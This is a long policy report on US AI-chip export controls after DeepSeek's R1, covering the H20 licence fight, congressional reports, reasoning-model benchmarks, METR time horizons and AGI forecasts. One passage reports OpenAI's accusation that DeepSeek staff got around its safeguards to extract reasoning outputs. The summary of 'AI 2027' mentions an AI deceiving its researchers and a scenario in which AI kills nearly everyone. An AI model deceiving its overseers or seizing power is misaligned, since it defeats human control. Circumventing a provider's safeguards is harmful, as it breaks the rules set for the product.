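Warren wrote to Lutnick again on 15 April, after reports that his department had shelved a plan to restrict the H20. She drew more directly on the technical news this time, explaining that reasoning models had raised demand for inference chips like the H20 (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She cited reports that Chinese technology companies had ordered more than a million of these chips, worth at least $16 billion, while American start-ups could not get enough chips.

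### What Gregory Allen told the House Science Committee

A House Science subcommittee held a hearing on DeepSeek on 8 April. The witnesses cautioned members against dismissing Chinese progress as mere imitation, according to Akin Gump's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025). One witness, Gregory Allen, directs an AI centre at CSIS and had worked on AI at the Defense Department. In his written testimony, *DeepSeek*, he saw some merit in one popular conclusion about R1, that export controls had failed to restrain China, but rejected another, that leading AI no longer needed huge numbers of advanced chips.

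Allen explained how the H800 loophole had arisen. Nvidia builds spare parts into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacture. It used the same mechanism, blowing fuses, to slow the links between finished A100s so that it could sell them to China as A800s. Officials had expected a redesign to take years. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China for the year ending October 2023, the month the government closed the loophole.

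Allen knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told him it was under way by early 2024. Journalists at The Information had interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, and each network showed evidence of completing H100 deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other servers to fool inspectors.

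None of this settles whether DeepSeek used smuggled chips. Allen noted that if it had, it would have had good reason to lie. But many of its engineering methods suit chips with slow links, which is strong evidence that it used H800s and that they were sufficient to train V3. It could also have had H100s, and some Chinese media had reported that it used them for R1.

He also thought DeepSeek got more coverage than its technical achievement warranted. He judged its January models comparable to the best American models of summer 2024, a gap of about half a year. He thought part of the excitement came from users of free chatbots seeing a model's chain of thought for the first time.

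Allen was more worried about Huawei. He testified that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer of Huawei's Ascend chips, had enough lithography machines to expand but lacked American tools for etching, depositing and inspecting layers of material. Two other Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, had bought such tools legally by promising to make only older chips. His sources said the companies had then sold spare tools to SMIC in a deal completed in early 2025. As a result, SMIC expected to produce 50,000 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of the year. That would be enough for millions of Ascend 910C chips a year if SMIC made nothing else, which Allen considered unlikely because Huawei also needed the capacity for phones and other products.

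These details came from unnamed sources, but they expose a weakness in the rules that tighter limits on Nvidia's chips would not fix. A control based on the buyer's identity fails if the buyer can resell the equipment to a neighbour. A ban on sales to anyone in China would be easier to enforce, but American toolmakers would lose more business.

### "DeepSeek Unmasked"

On 16 April 2025, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. They accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers, copying American models and using restricted chips.

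The claim about data rested partly on DeepSeek's privacy policy, under which it stored users' information in China. The security firm Feroot had also found code in DeepSeek's web login page that linked it to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that American regulators had barred from the US market. The House Select Committee on the CCP called the extent of the data transmission "unconfirmed" but still described the app and website as a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering. The risk applies to DeepSeek's app and website, but a company can run the downloadable model on its own computers without sending DeepSeek any data.

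To support its claim about censorship, the committee cited a test in which DeepSeek's chatbot altered or suppressed 85% of its answers on topics the Chinese government considers sensitive.

The charge of copying came mainly from OpenAI, which told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract "reasoning outputs" and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. If true, this weakens the argument that OpenAI had hidden o1's chains of thought too well for anyone to copy them. DeepSeek said V3's base model might have picked up OpenAI's answers from ordinary web pages, but that explanation does not cover the later stages of training, where reasoning outputs and graded answers would be most useful. The committee quoted only a passage of OpenAI's letter, and outsiders cannot check the rest. The committee also called the copying "unlawful", but the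 only specific breach it identified was of American companies' terms of service. OpenAI repeated the accusation in February 2026 and said DeepSeek had kept copying over the previous year, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026).

The committee relied on a chip estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which had cited anonymous industry sources. The table combines this estimate with the rules in force when DeepSeek could have bought each chip.

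| Chip | Estimated number held | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Legal until October 2022; DeepSeek bought its stock before then |
| H800 | 10,000 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Still legal when SemiAnalysis published its estimate in January 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never legal to sell to China |

The H100s, a sixth of the total, are the only chips that must have reached DeepSeek illegally. The committee wrote, accurately, that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that were "currently restricted", but a reader could easily take this to mean that the chips had been illegal when DeepSeek bought them. Nine days later, the committee's newsletter, *The Select* (2025), stated as fact that Nvidia chips had been "illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek.

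The committee also overstated its strongest-sounding evidence of smuggling. It wrote that Singapore had charged three people in connection with illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, but the Reuters article it cited reported fraud charges, which the media had linked to Nvidia chips.

The House Select Committee on the CCP recommended controls on the H20, tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, more money for BIS, rewards for whistle-blowers and restrictions on cloud access to American chips. Calcalist reported that it also demanded that Nvidia disclose all customers in 11 Asian countries that had bought at least 499 AI chips since 2020. By January 2026 Nvidia had given the committee documents that, according to Moolenaar, showed it had provided "extensive technical support" to DeepSeek. The committee quoted Nvidia as explaining that the relationship served to promote the AI "ecosystem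 flywheel" and improve its own products. Such support is not evidence of smuggling, though it may trouble the hawks.

### The Chip Security Act

One of the committee's recommendations was to require chips to verify their location. On 8 May Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require this of export-controlled chips within six months of becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if their chips had been diverted or tampered with.

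This would help against smuggling, but not against the legal sales that could account for five-sixths of DeepSeek's estimated stock. *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (2025) mentions neither DeepSeek nor AGI. Cotton argued that better security would let the United States "continue to expand access" to its technology, and his bill includes yearly recommendations on making export controls more flexible. A supporter of export-led diffusion could accept that reasoning as readily as a China hawk. The bill had not become law by March 2026, when Cotton and its House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, asked Lutnick to begin applying parts of it himself (*Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick*, 2026).

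### Did the hawks argue from AGI timelines?

The hawks gave mostly military reasons. Warren and Hawley wrote that frontier models were "essential to Beijing's efforts to modernize its military" and surveil its population. In an April letter, Warren warned that the H20 and similar chips would "powerfully shape the balance of military power in the Pacific". Neither letter contained a forecast of AGI.

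"DeepSeek Unmasked", a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, came closest to addressing AGI timelines. The committee advised national security agencies to monitor China's progress toward "highly advanced AI systems (such as artificial general intelligence)" and to prepare contingency plans for competition over such systems. The report mentions AGI only in parentheses and gives no date or probability for it. The committee warned that an adversary's AI might prove "a decisive advantage before a conflict starts", which resembles Amodei's argument, but did not estimate when that could happen. The report opens with an unnamed American AI executive's claim that the US–China gap was about three months.

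The same priorities showed in July, when the administration decided to allow H20 sales to China again after restricting them in April. Moolenaar agreed that the sales would spread American technology and pay for the next generation of chips, according to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). He objected because he thought the controls were mainly meant to keep American components out of China's military. In his letter to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), he proposed limiting exports to chips only slightly better than those China could make itself.

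The hawks gave no timeline, so they did not say how long the controls would have to work. Moolenaar's proposed limit would rise as Chinese chips improved. If Huawei progressed as quickly as Allen feared, the United States would soon be selling China much stronger chips.

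## Reasoning models and the H20 chip

R1 was one of several reasoning models that companies announced between September 2024 and April 2025, and OpenAI's were the strongest. The models' results led some people to expect AGI sooner. They also strengthened the case against selling China Nvidia's H20 chip, which was poor for training but good for inference.

### How a model gains from working longer

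An ordinary language model does roughly the same amount of computing for every token, so it uses little more computing on a hard question than on an easy one unless its answer is longer. A reasoning model can generate thousands of tokens of chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the time o1 spent on each problem. OpenAI plotted computing on a logarithmic scale, which means that each equal gain in accuracy required several times more computing than the last.

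A developer can also run the model on the same question many times. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. When OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, which multiplied the computing by 64, o1's score rose 9 points to 83%. When a trained scoring function chose among 1,000 answers, the score rose to 93%.

These methods work best on the kind of problem that suited R1's training. A program can find the most common answer among 64 numbers but not among 64 essays, and a scoring function helps only if it gives good answers higher scores. In an OpenAI test, people comparing anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o strongly preferred o1-preview's for coding, data analysis and mathematics, but not for some language tasks.

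### o3 and the ARC-AGI puzzles

OpenAI previewed its o3 reasoning model on 20 December 2024. Its result on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that are easy for people, attracted the most attention. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. According to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. On 100 puzzles that ARC Prize had kept from general release, o3 scored 75.7%, and with about 172 times as much computing it scored 87.5%.

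In the first test o3 made 6 attempts at each puzzle, and in the second it made 1,024. ARC Prize's token counts average about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both tests, so the additional computing went into more attempts rather than longer ones. The extra attempts roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. At prices that ARC Prize applied later, the cost per puzzle rose from $26 to $4,560, compared with the roughly $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

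ARC Prize wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". In the same post, it said that o3 was not AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and predicted that o3 might score below 30% on a harder version of the test. Another reason for caution was that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. A large combination of programs from ARC Prize's own competition that used little compute could also reach 81% on another hidden set, so a high score did not require anything like general intelligence.

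The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at a low reasoning setting and 53% at a medium one, but under 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, too few for a fair score. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released model had less computing power available for each answer, was tuned for chat and other products, and had not been trained directly on the puzzles.

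Anyone who changed their AGI forecast in December because of the 87.5% score was therefore relying on an expensive demonstration of a system that customers never received. Reasoning models had still improved a great deal, though by less than the December headlines implied. The 53% score was about ten times GPT-4o's, less than a year after GPT-4o came out, and ARC Prize found that models using a single ordinary chain of thought tended to score no higher than about 30%.

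### METR's measurements of task length

A model's puzzle scores are hard to relate to the useful work it can do. In March 2025 METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed a more practical measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks, mostly in software. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking out the file that contains a certain kind of program. Ninety-seven took between a minute and 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers took the average time of those who succeeded.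 For 21 tasks they had to estimate the time themselves. They then ran each AI model about eight times on each task and fitted this curve to its results:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts a number into a probability and gives 50% at zero, so a model has a 50% chance of success when *t* equals *h*. For o3, which the researchers added in a later version of the paper, *h* was about 110 minutes. They found that horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter, or about 18 to 28 minutes for o3. Because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, o3's chance would fall to 20% on tasks of about 7 to 11 hours.

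GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Between GPT-2 and o3, horizons doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Among the 2024 models alone, they doubled every 143 days. The table extends both rates from o3's release in April 2025. In it, a week is 40 working hours, a month is 167, and the 80% horizon is assumed to be a fifth of the 50% horizon.

| Task length and success rate | Doubling every 143 days | Doubling every 207 days |
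|---|---|---|
| One week, 50% | January 2027 | October 2027 |
| One week, 80% | December 2027 | February 2029 |
| One month, 50% | November 2027 | December 2028 |
| One month, 80% | September 2028 | April 2030 |

The choice of rate and success level moves these dates by years. But METR's announcement of the research, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), pointed out that even a tenfold error in the horizons themselves would shift the dates by only about two years, because a factor of ten is just over three doublings.

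A bigger uncertainty is whether the tasks resemble real jobs. The models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, although they improved on these at a similar rate. The horizon also depends on whose time the researchers measure. On real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the models' success matched the contractors' times better. A model with a one-hour horizon might therefore do work that takes an experienced employee only a few minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique, confirmed that human time was a good overall guide to how hard METR's tasks were for AI models. It also found an irregularity between 2 and 30 minutes that a single smooth curve misses.

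METR's research supported the view that the reasoning models showed fast progress, at least for software. But it did not show that AGI was near, and METR said in the announcement that the best AI agents could not carry out substantial projects alone or reliably do even simple remote office work. The research also did not measure the US–China gap.

### Powerful AI by 2027

On 6 March 2025, Anthropic sent its recommendations for the AI Action Plan to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Anthropic defined "powerful AI", a higher standard than AGI, as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use any interface a person uses for digital work, can work alone for hours, days or even weeks, and can control laboratory equipment and robots.

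Anthropic gave no probabilities for when powerful AI would arrive, and its statements varied in confidence. In the submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also that it "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. On its website, Anthropic said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Someone who thought there was a one-in-ten chance of powerful AI by 2027 could agree with the first statement but not the other two.

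Anthropic based the date on "current research trajectories". METR published its study 13 days later, so Anthropic could not have cited it, and Amodei had already given much the same date in January. METR's trend fits one part of the definition, since it implies that AI will complete week-long software tasks with a 50% success rate sometime in 2027. It provides little evidence about whether AI will be able to do Nobel-level work in biology or use laboratory equipment.

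Anthropic made four requests about chips:

- The government should restrict the H20.
- Countries at high risk of smuggling should have to sign agreements with the United States before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips.
- The government should consider lowering the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders, which covered purchases of up to about $40 million.
- BIS should get more money for enforcement.

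The new models were the reason for the first request. Anthropic explained that H20s were worse than H100s for initial training but excelled at generating text, a fundamental part of advanced reinforcement learning. In R1's training, for example, the model had to write 16 answers to each question before it could learn from them. This reason holds whether powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2035. The date mattered more for the request's urgency and for Anthropic's separate proposal that the United States build 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027.

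A month later, in April, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published "AI 2027", the best-known forecast for 2027. "AI 2027" tells a detailed story in which a fictional American company automates its programming early in 2027, then uses AI to speed up its research, and has AI far beyond human ability by about the end of the year. The accompanying forecast used METR's measurements but allowed for each doubling to take less time than the one before. Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, although their median forecasts were somewhat later.

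In the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing and falls behind, so it steals the weights of the leading American model. That leaves the American lead so short that officials are afraid to slow down when researchers find signs that their AI is deceiving them. In one ending they carry on and AI kills nearly everyone, while in the other they slow down, and their advantage in chips gives them time to make the AI safer. This argument for denying China chips differs from the hawks' military one because it values a lead mainly as time that the leader could use for safety. But if the theft of one file can remove most of the lead, restricting chips is not enough. Anthropic had similarly warned in March that the theft of a single leading model could undermine the whole system of export controls.

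Vice President JD Vance told The New York Times in May that he had read "AI 2027". When asked about a pause in AI development, he worried that China would not pause too.

### Why the H20 suits reasoning models

The H20 can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware, about one seventh of the H100's 1,980 trillion. But the H20 has more memory, 96 gigabytes (GB) to the H100's 80, and can read it faster, at 4,000 GB a second to the H100's 3,350.

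Because a chip has to read the weights again for every token, its maximum speed for one user is:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 70 GB. If it uses every weight for every token, the chip has to read all 70 GB from memory each time. The H20 reads 4,000 GB a second, so it can write at most 57 tokens a second. The H100 reads 3,350 GB a second and can write at most 48. Processor speed hardly affects these limits. Each token needs about two operations per weight, or 140 billion in all, and the H20's processor, the slower of the two, could do that 2,110 times a second. It is therefore idle 97% of the time while the weights are read from memory.

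Companies reduce this waste by serving many users at once, because a chip can read a weight once and use it for all of them. This helps the H100 more than the H20, since the H100 has far more idle arithmetic capacity. But each chip also has to store and read a separate record of the text so far for each user, and that record grows with every token. The table shows the theoretical limits for one chip running the same model.

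| Use | H20, tokens per second | H100, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| One user, short text | 57 | 48 |
| As many users as fit, each with a 1 GB record | 1,080 (26 users) | 420 (10 users) |
| As many users as fit, each with a 0.1 GB record | 2,110 (limited by arithmetic) | 4,190 (100 users) |

The H20 is much faster than the H100 when the records a model keeps of the text so far are long, because it has more room for them after loading the weights. When the records are short, the H100 is about twice as fast. Real speeds are lower, and companies usually spread a large model over several chips, which leaves more room for records and narrows the H20's advantage. Still, reasoning models tend to favor the H20 because they write long chains of thought. In *Ban the H20*, a guest article for ChinaTalk, Somala wrote that the H20 produces 20% more tokens per second than the H100 when a chip serves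 few users.

Somala noted, however, that DeepSeek's models compress their record of earlier text by over 90%, so arithmetic rather than memory again limits their speed on short and medium-length texts. This design made chips like the H100 relatively more valuable for much ordinary use, though memory could still limit long reasoning.

He also suggested that China might outdo the United States in inference. He calculated that China could run twice as much inference if controls left it with one fifteenth of the hardware but its software were 30 times as efficient. This is unconvincing, because his estimate that R1 cost 27 times less to run than o1 is close to the difference in price, and because American companies could adopt DeepSeek's published methods.

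The H20's strength was known before 2025. In November 2023, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) of SemiAnalysis reported that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at inference. Reasoning models made that advantage matter much more.

### The licence requirement of April 2025

In April the Washington think tank Institute for Progress estimated in *The H20 Problem* that the Chinese orders that had alarmed Warren, for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, totaled about 1.3 million H20s. It warned that they would more than double China's stock. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* estimates that legal deliveries of all Nvidia chips to China in 2024 totaled roughly one million.

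The Institute for Progress argued that BIS could stop the shipments without a new rule. Since 2022 the government had restricted chips for Chinese supercomputers, defined by their total computing power within a given space. To stay under the limit, the three buyers would have had to spread their H20s over about 500 data centres, with no more than about 2,700 chips in each. The Institute thought this very unlikely, because AI companies benefit from keeping their chips in one place. It also calculated that Tencent had probably already exceeded the limit when it trained a large model on H20s.

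The government had already acted. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated 15 April, officials told the company on 9 April that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. The requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its speed in exchanging data with other chips, or a combination of the two. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. In May, Nvidia (2025) reported that the loss was $4.5 billion, in a quarter when it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s.

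The new limit on memory bandwidth targeted what made the H20 useful for reasoning models, but officials gave a different reason for it. They told Nvidia that Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld, 2025) quotes a Commerce Department spokesperson who referred only to the president's directive to protect "national and economic security". The supercomputer rule gave the government a quick legal basis, so concern about supercomputers may not have been its only motive. But no official publicly connected the decision to o3, METR's results or a date for AGI.

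### The reversal in July and the revenue deal in August

On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences and that it would soon resume H20 sales. The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States would sell China only its "fourth best" chip and would stay "one step ahead of what they can build, so they keep buying our chips", as quoted by Quartz. He said the aim was to sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack".

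The argument depends on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Developers use it to write programs for Nvidia's chips, and moving those programs to a Huawei chip takes time and expertise. As long as Chinese engineers use CUDA, they improve tools for Nvidia's chips rather than Huawei's, and their employers' money goes to Nvidia. If Washington bans Nvidia's chips, those engineers have to learn Huawei's platform and may never return to CUDA.

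This argument is serious, but it applies poorly to the H20. Dependence on CUDA is strongest among researchers who design and train new models. Running a finished model requires fewer kinds of programs, and the person using a chatbot doesn't know or care which chip produced the answer. DeepSeek had already adapted its software to Huawei's Ascend 910C and reached about 60% of the H100's inference performance, according to Somala. Selling H20s therefore helped Chinese companies most with running models, the work they could most easily switch to other chips.

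"Fourth best" was also misleading, because a chip's rank depends on what is measured. The H20 is far slower at arithmetic than the H100, which was still illegal to sell to China, but it has more memory and higher memory bandwidth.

Officials also gave other reasons for the decision. Lutnick linked it to a deal with China over rare-earth magnets, according to Newsio's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick says China is only getting Nvidia's 4th best AI* (2025). Financial News reported that David Sacks compared AI to the dollar and said he wanted American AI to become the world standard. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed that Huawei and other Chinese companies "already have an equivalent chip". Democrats on the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted Bessent's claim in a letter to the Commerce Department and argued that the administration had misled the public either in April or in July.

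Bessent's claim that Huawei's chip was equivalent to the H20 was doubtful. According to Institute for Progress figures, the Ascend 910C had about half the H20's inference performance, and Huawei could make far fewer chips than Chinese companies wanted. His claim is also hard to reconcile with Lutnick's claim that the H20 was a step ahead.

In his July letter to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, John Moolenaar said that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese companies could make. He reminded Lutnick of his promise at his confirmation hearing to stop China "using our tools to compete with us". Like Lutnick, Moolenaar accepted exports of chips slightly better than China's own. They disagreed mainly about how much better the H20 was.

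The Institute for Progress also objected that Nvidia could already sell every chip it could make, so each H20 made for China used manufacturing capacity that could have supplied an American company. This was true of future production but less true of the H20s already in Nvidia's warehouses, which Nvidia had designed for China and had to write off when it could not sell them there.

AGI timelines affect this argument too. Somala pointed out that old chips stay useful for inference much longer than for training, so H20s sold in 2025 would probably still be running in 2027. If AGI arrives that year, they would add to China's computing power when the United States would least want it, but if it arrives in the late 2030s, they will be obsolete. In July, Lutnick, Sacks and Bessent defended the sales on grounds of market share, trade and Chinese competition, rather than by arguing that AGI was far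 away.

In August Trump made the licences conditional on Nvidia and its American rival AMD giving the government 15% of their revenue from the H20 and AMD's equivalent chip in China. He told reporters on 11 August that he had first asked for 20%, and he called the H20 "obsolete". The government's share of the $16 billion of orders reported in the spring would have been $2.4 billion. Lawyers questioned the deal because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law bars fees for licence applications. The deal was also hard to reconcile with the reason given in April, since a payment to the US Treasury does not keep a chip out of a Chinese supercomputer.

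The Chinese government meanwhile told technology companies to halt H20 orders after Lutnick's remark about addiction, which some senior leaders found insulting, according to the Financial Times report cited in OODA Loop's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*. In November Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that H20 sales in the latest quarter had been only about $50 million and that large orders had never materialised.

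## Exporting American AI as the answer to a close race

The market-share argument that officials used for the H20 in July 2025 had started as an argument about friendlier countries. Its main advocate in the White House was David Sacks. It runs like this:

1. DeepSeek showed that Chinese models are only months behind, so the United States cannot rely on having better models.
2. Chips are harder to copy. A country that builds its AI on American chips and software will keep buying them, so market share lasts longer than a lead in models.
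3. If the United States limits sales to friendly countries, they will turn to Huawei, which will gain money and customers.

Sacks concluded that the United States should sell widely while its chips were still clearly better than Huawei's.

"Before DeepSeek, people thought that Chinese AI models were years behind," Sacks told Bloomberg, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*. In June he again said China was three to six months behind the US. The White House then clarified that he meant models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. On 20 June Sacks put Nvidia's lead over Huawei at one and a half to two years, Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* (2025) reported. On these figures, the US lead in chips was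 at least twice as long as its lead in models.

Sacks supported some limits on sales to China. He said the leading American chip should not go there, and he thought the most important export control was the ban on selling China extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns. In July he called the H20 "deprecated" and said the United States should take market share from Huawei, according to *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025). But the market-share argument contains no reason to exclude China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, warned in June that if the United States stayed out of China, Huawei had both China and "everybody else" covered.

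### The AI Diffusion Rule and the Gulf agreements

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (BIS, 2025) says the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The announcement doesn't mention DeepSeek or AGI. Chipmakers and some of the affected countries had objected to the rule in January, before DeepSeek released R1.

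BIS issued three pieces of guidance the same day. In one, it stated that everyone, including foreigners, was prohibited from using or selling three of Huawei's Ascend chips, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2025). The other two dealt with smuggling and the use of American chips for Chinese AI models. The administration was therefore making American chips easier to buy and Huawei's legally riskier to use. BIS also promised to replace the rule but did not formally revoke it until November 2026, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*.

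Also in May, the administration and the United Arab Emirates announced plans to build the largest AI campus outside the United States. American rules had restricted most AI chip exports to the region since 2023, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have made such a project difficult. An American cloud company with a general authorisation could have put no more than 7% of its controlled chips in the UAE, so it would have needed about 1.4 million worldwide to install 100,000 there.

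On 8 May, the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed a compromise that would keep the country tiers but treat partners such as India, Israel and Poland better, do more to stop smuggling to China, and use access to chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". It warned that excessive export controls would cut American companies off from major markets and could endanger the country's lead in AI. The administration made deals but gave up the tiers.

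### What the AI Action Plan asked for

On 23 July the administration made exports a general policy. *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) proposed selling the full American technology stack, from chips to applications, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". It said that failing to meet their demand would be "an unforced error", because they would turn to America's rivals. The same day Trump signed an executive order that gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export programme. The think tank CNAS (2025) described this as a shift from restricting American AI abroad to promoting it, which the rescission and the Gulf deals had already pointed to.

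The administration did not give up chip denial, however. In the same chapter it called keeping advanced computing from foreign adversaries a matter of national security, and it proposed to:

- explore location checks on advanced chips, an idea that Senator Cotton had put into his Chip Security Act in May;
- increase monitoring of how buyers use American chips in countries where smuggling is likely;
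- restrict more of the components that go into chipmaking machines, since existing controls covered the major machines but not many of their parts;
- press allies to adopt American controls, if necessary with tariffs and with a rule that applies American export law to some foreign-made products.

A China hawk could have supported all of these. What to sell to China itself was a harder question, and the chapter does not mention the H20, although Nvidia had announced nine days earlier that the government would allow its sale. The White House assumed that rivals would catch up quickly, writing that the security risks of the best American models were probably a preview of what foreign adversaries would have "in the near future".

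The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) also promised a supportive environment for open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. It said these models could become global standards in business and research and therefore had "geostrategic value". DeepSeek had shown how quickly a good free model can spread, and an American alternative might keep foreign developers from building on Chinese models. But customers can run American open models on Huawei's chips, so encouraging open models may spread American AI without creating any dependence on American hardware.

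### How OpenAI used DeepSeek

OpenAI had combined similar ideas in its submission for the Plan on 13 March, a week after Anthropic's. OpenAI (2025) wrote that R1 was at best on par with several American models but mattered as a measure of the competition, because DeepSeek showed that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It described America's AI industry as approaching AGI and China as determined to overtake it by 2030. It therefore argued that export policy should aim at "winning diffusion", meaning getting as much of the world as possible to build on American AI.

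OpenAI wanted to change the AI Diffusion Rule rather than abolish it. The next table compares the three policies.

| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | OpenAI, March 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly countries | No limits for 18 allies and caps for about 120 other countries | No caps for countries that commit to democratic AI principles and pose little smuggling risk | Full-stack exports to any country that joins the American alliance |
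| Countries with a smuggling risk | Mostly the same caps | Tighter security requirements until they improve | More monitoring and possibly location checks |
| China | Presumption of refusal for advanced chips | Existing controls, possibly extended to chips for large-scale inference and reinforcement learning | Continued denial of advanced computing and new controls on chipmaking components |
| Open-weight models | Exempt from controls | Readily available to developers in friendly countries | Government support |

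Extending the controls to inference chips would have covered the H20, though OpenAI did not name it. Anthropic had asked for the same restriction. Both companies expected powerful AI soon and wanted China to have fewer inference chips, but they disagreed about exports to other countries, such as India and the UAE. Anthropic wanted the government to consider lowering the exemption for small orders, while OpenAI wanted to remove the country caps.

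In the same submission, OpenAI also used DeepSeek to argue that American companies should be free to train on copyrighted material. It wrote that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data and American companies did not. OpenAI had a commercial interest in each request, since it sold its services worldwide and trained its models on large amounts of other people's text.

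### Can the United States rely on its lead in models?

The US lead in AI may be reliable even if it is short. In April 2026, fifteen months after R1's release, the researcher Kyle Chan testified to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that China's best models were still several months or more behind. He attributed Chinese labs' shortage of computing power partly to export controls and partly to a lack of capital. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

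If Chan was right, the United States was keeping its lead in models partly by denying China advanced chips. Sacks could accept this, because he also opposed selling China the best chips. But it weakens his claim that market share is the more durable advantage. And even a lead of a few months could matter a lot if AGI is near, as Amodei argued.

### Do American chips create lasting dependence?

Supporters of exports often assume that a country's choice of AI supplier is close to permanent. *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, a Washington Examiner commentary supporting the export programme, says that a country's decision to build its hospitals, power grids or financial system on American AI becomes "nearly impossible to reverse once the infrastructure is in place".

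This is plausible for a hospital's whole system, which includes patient records, trained staff and long contracts, but much less so for the chips it runs on. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system ran DeepSeek's models faster than the systems Nvidia was allowed to sell in China, though it drew four times as much power. DeepSeek had trained those models on Nvidia chips, which did not prevent them from later running on Huawei's.

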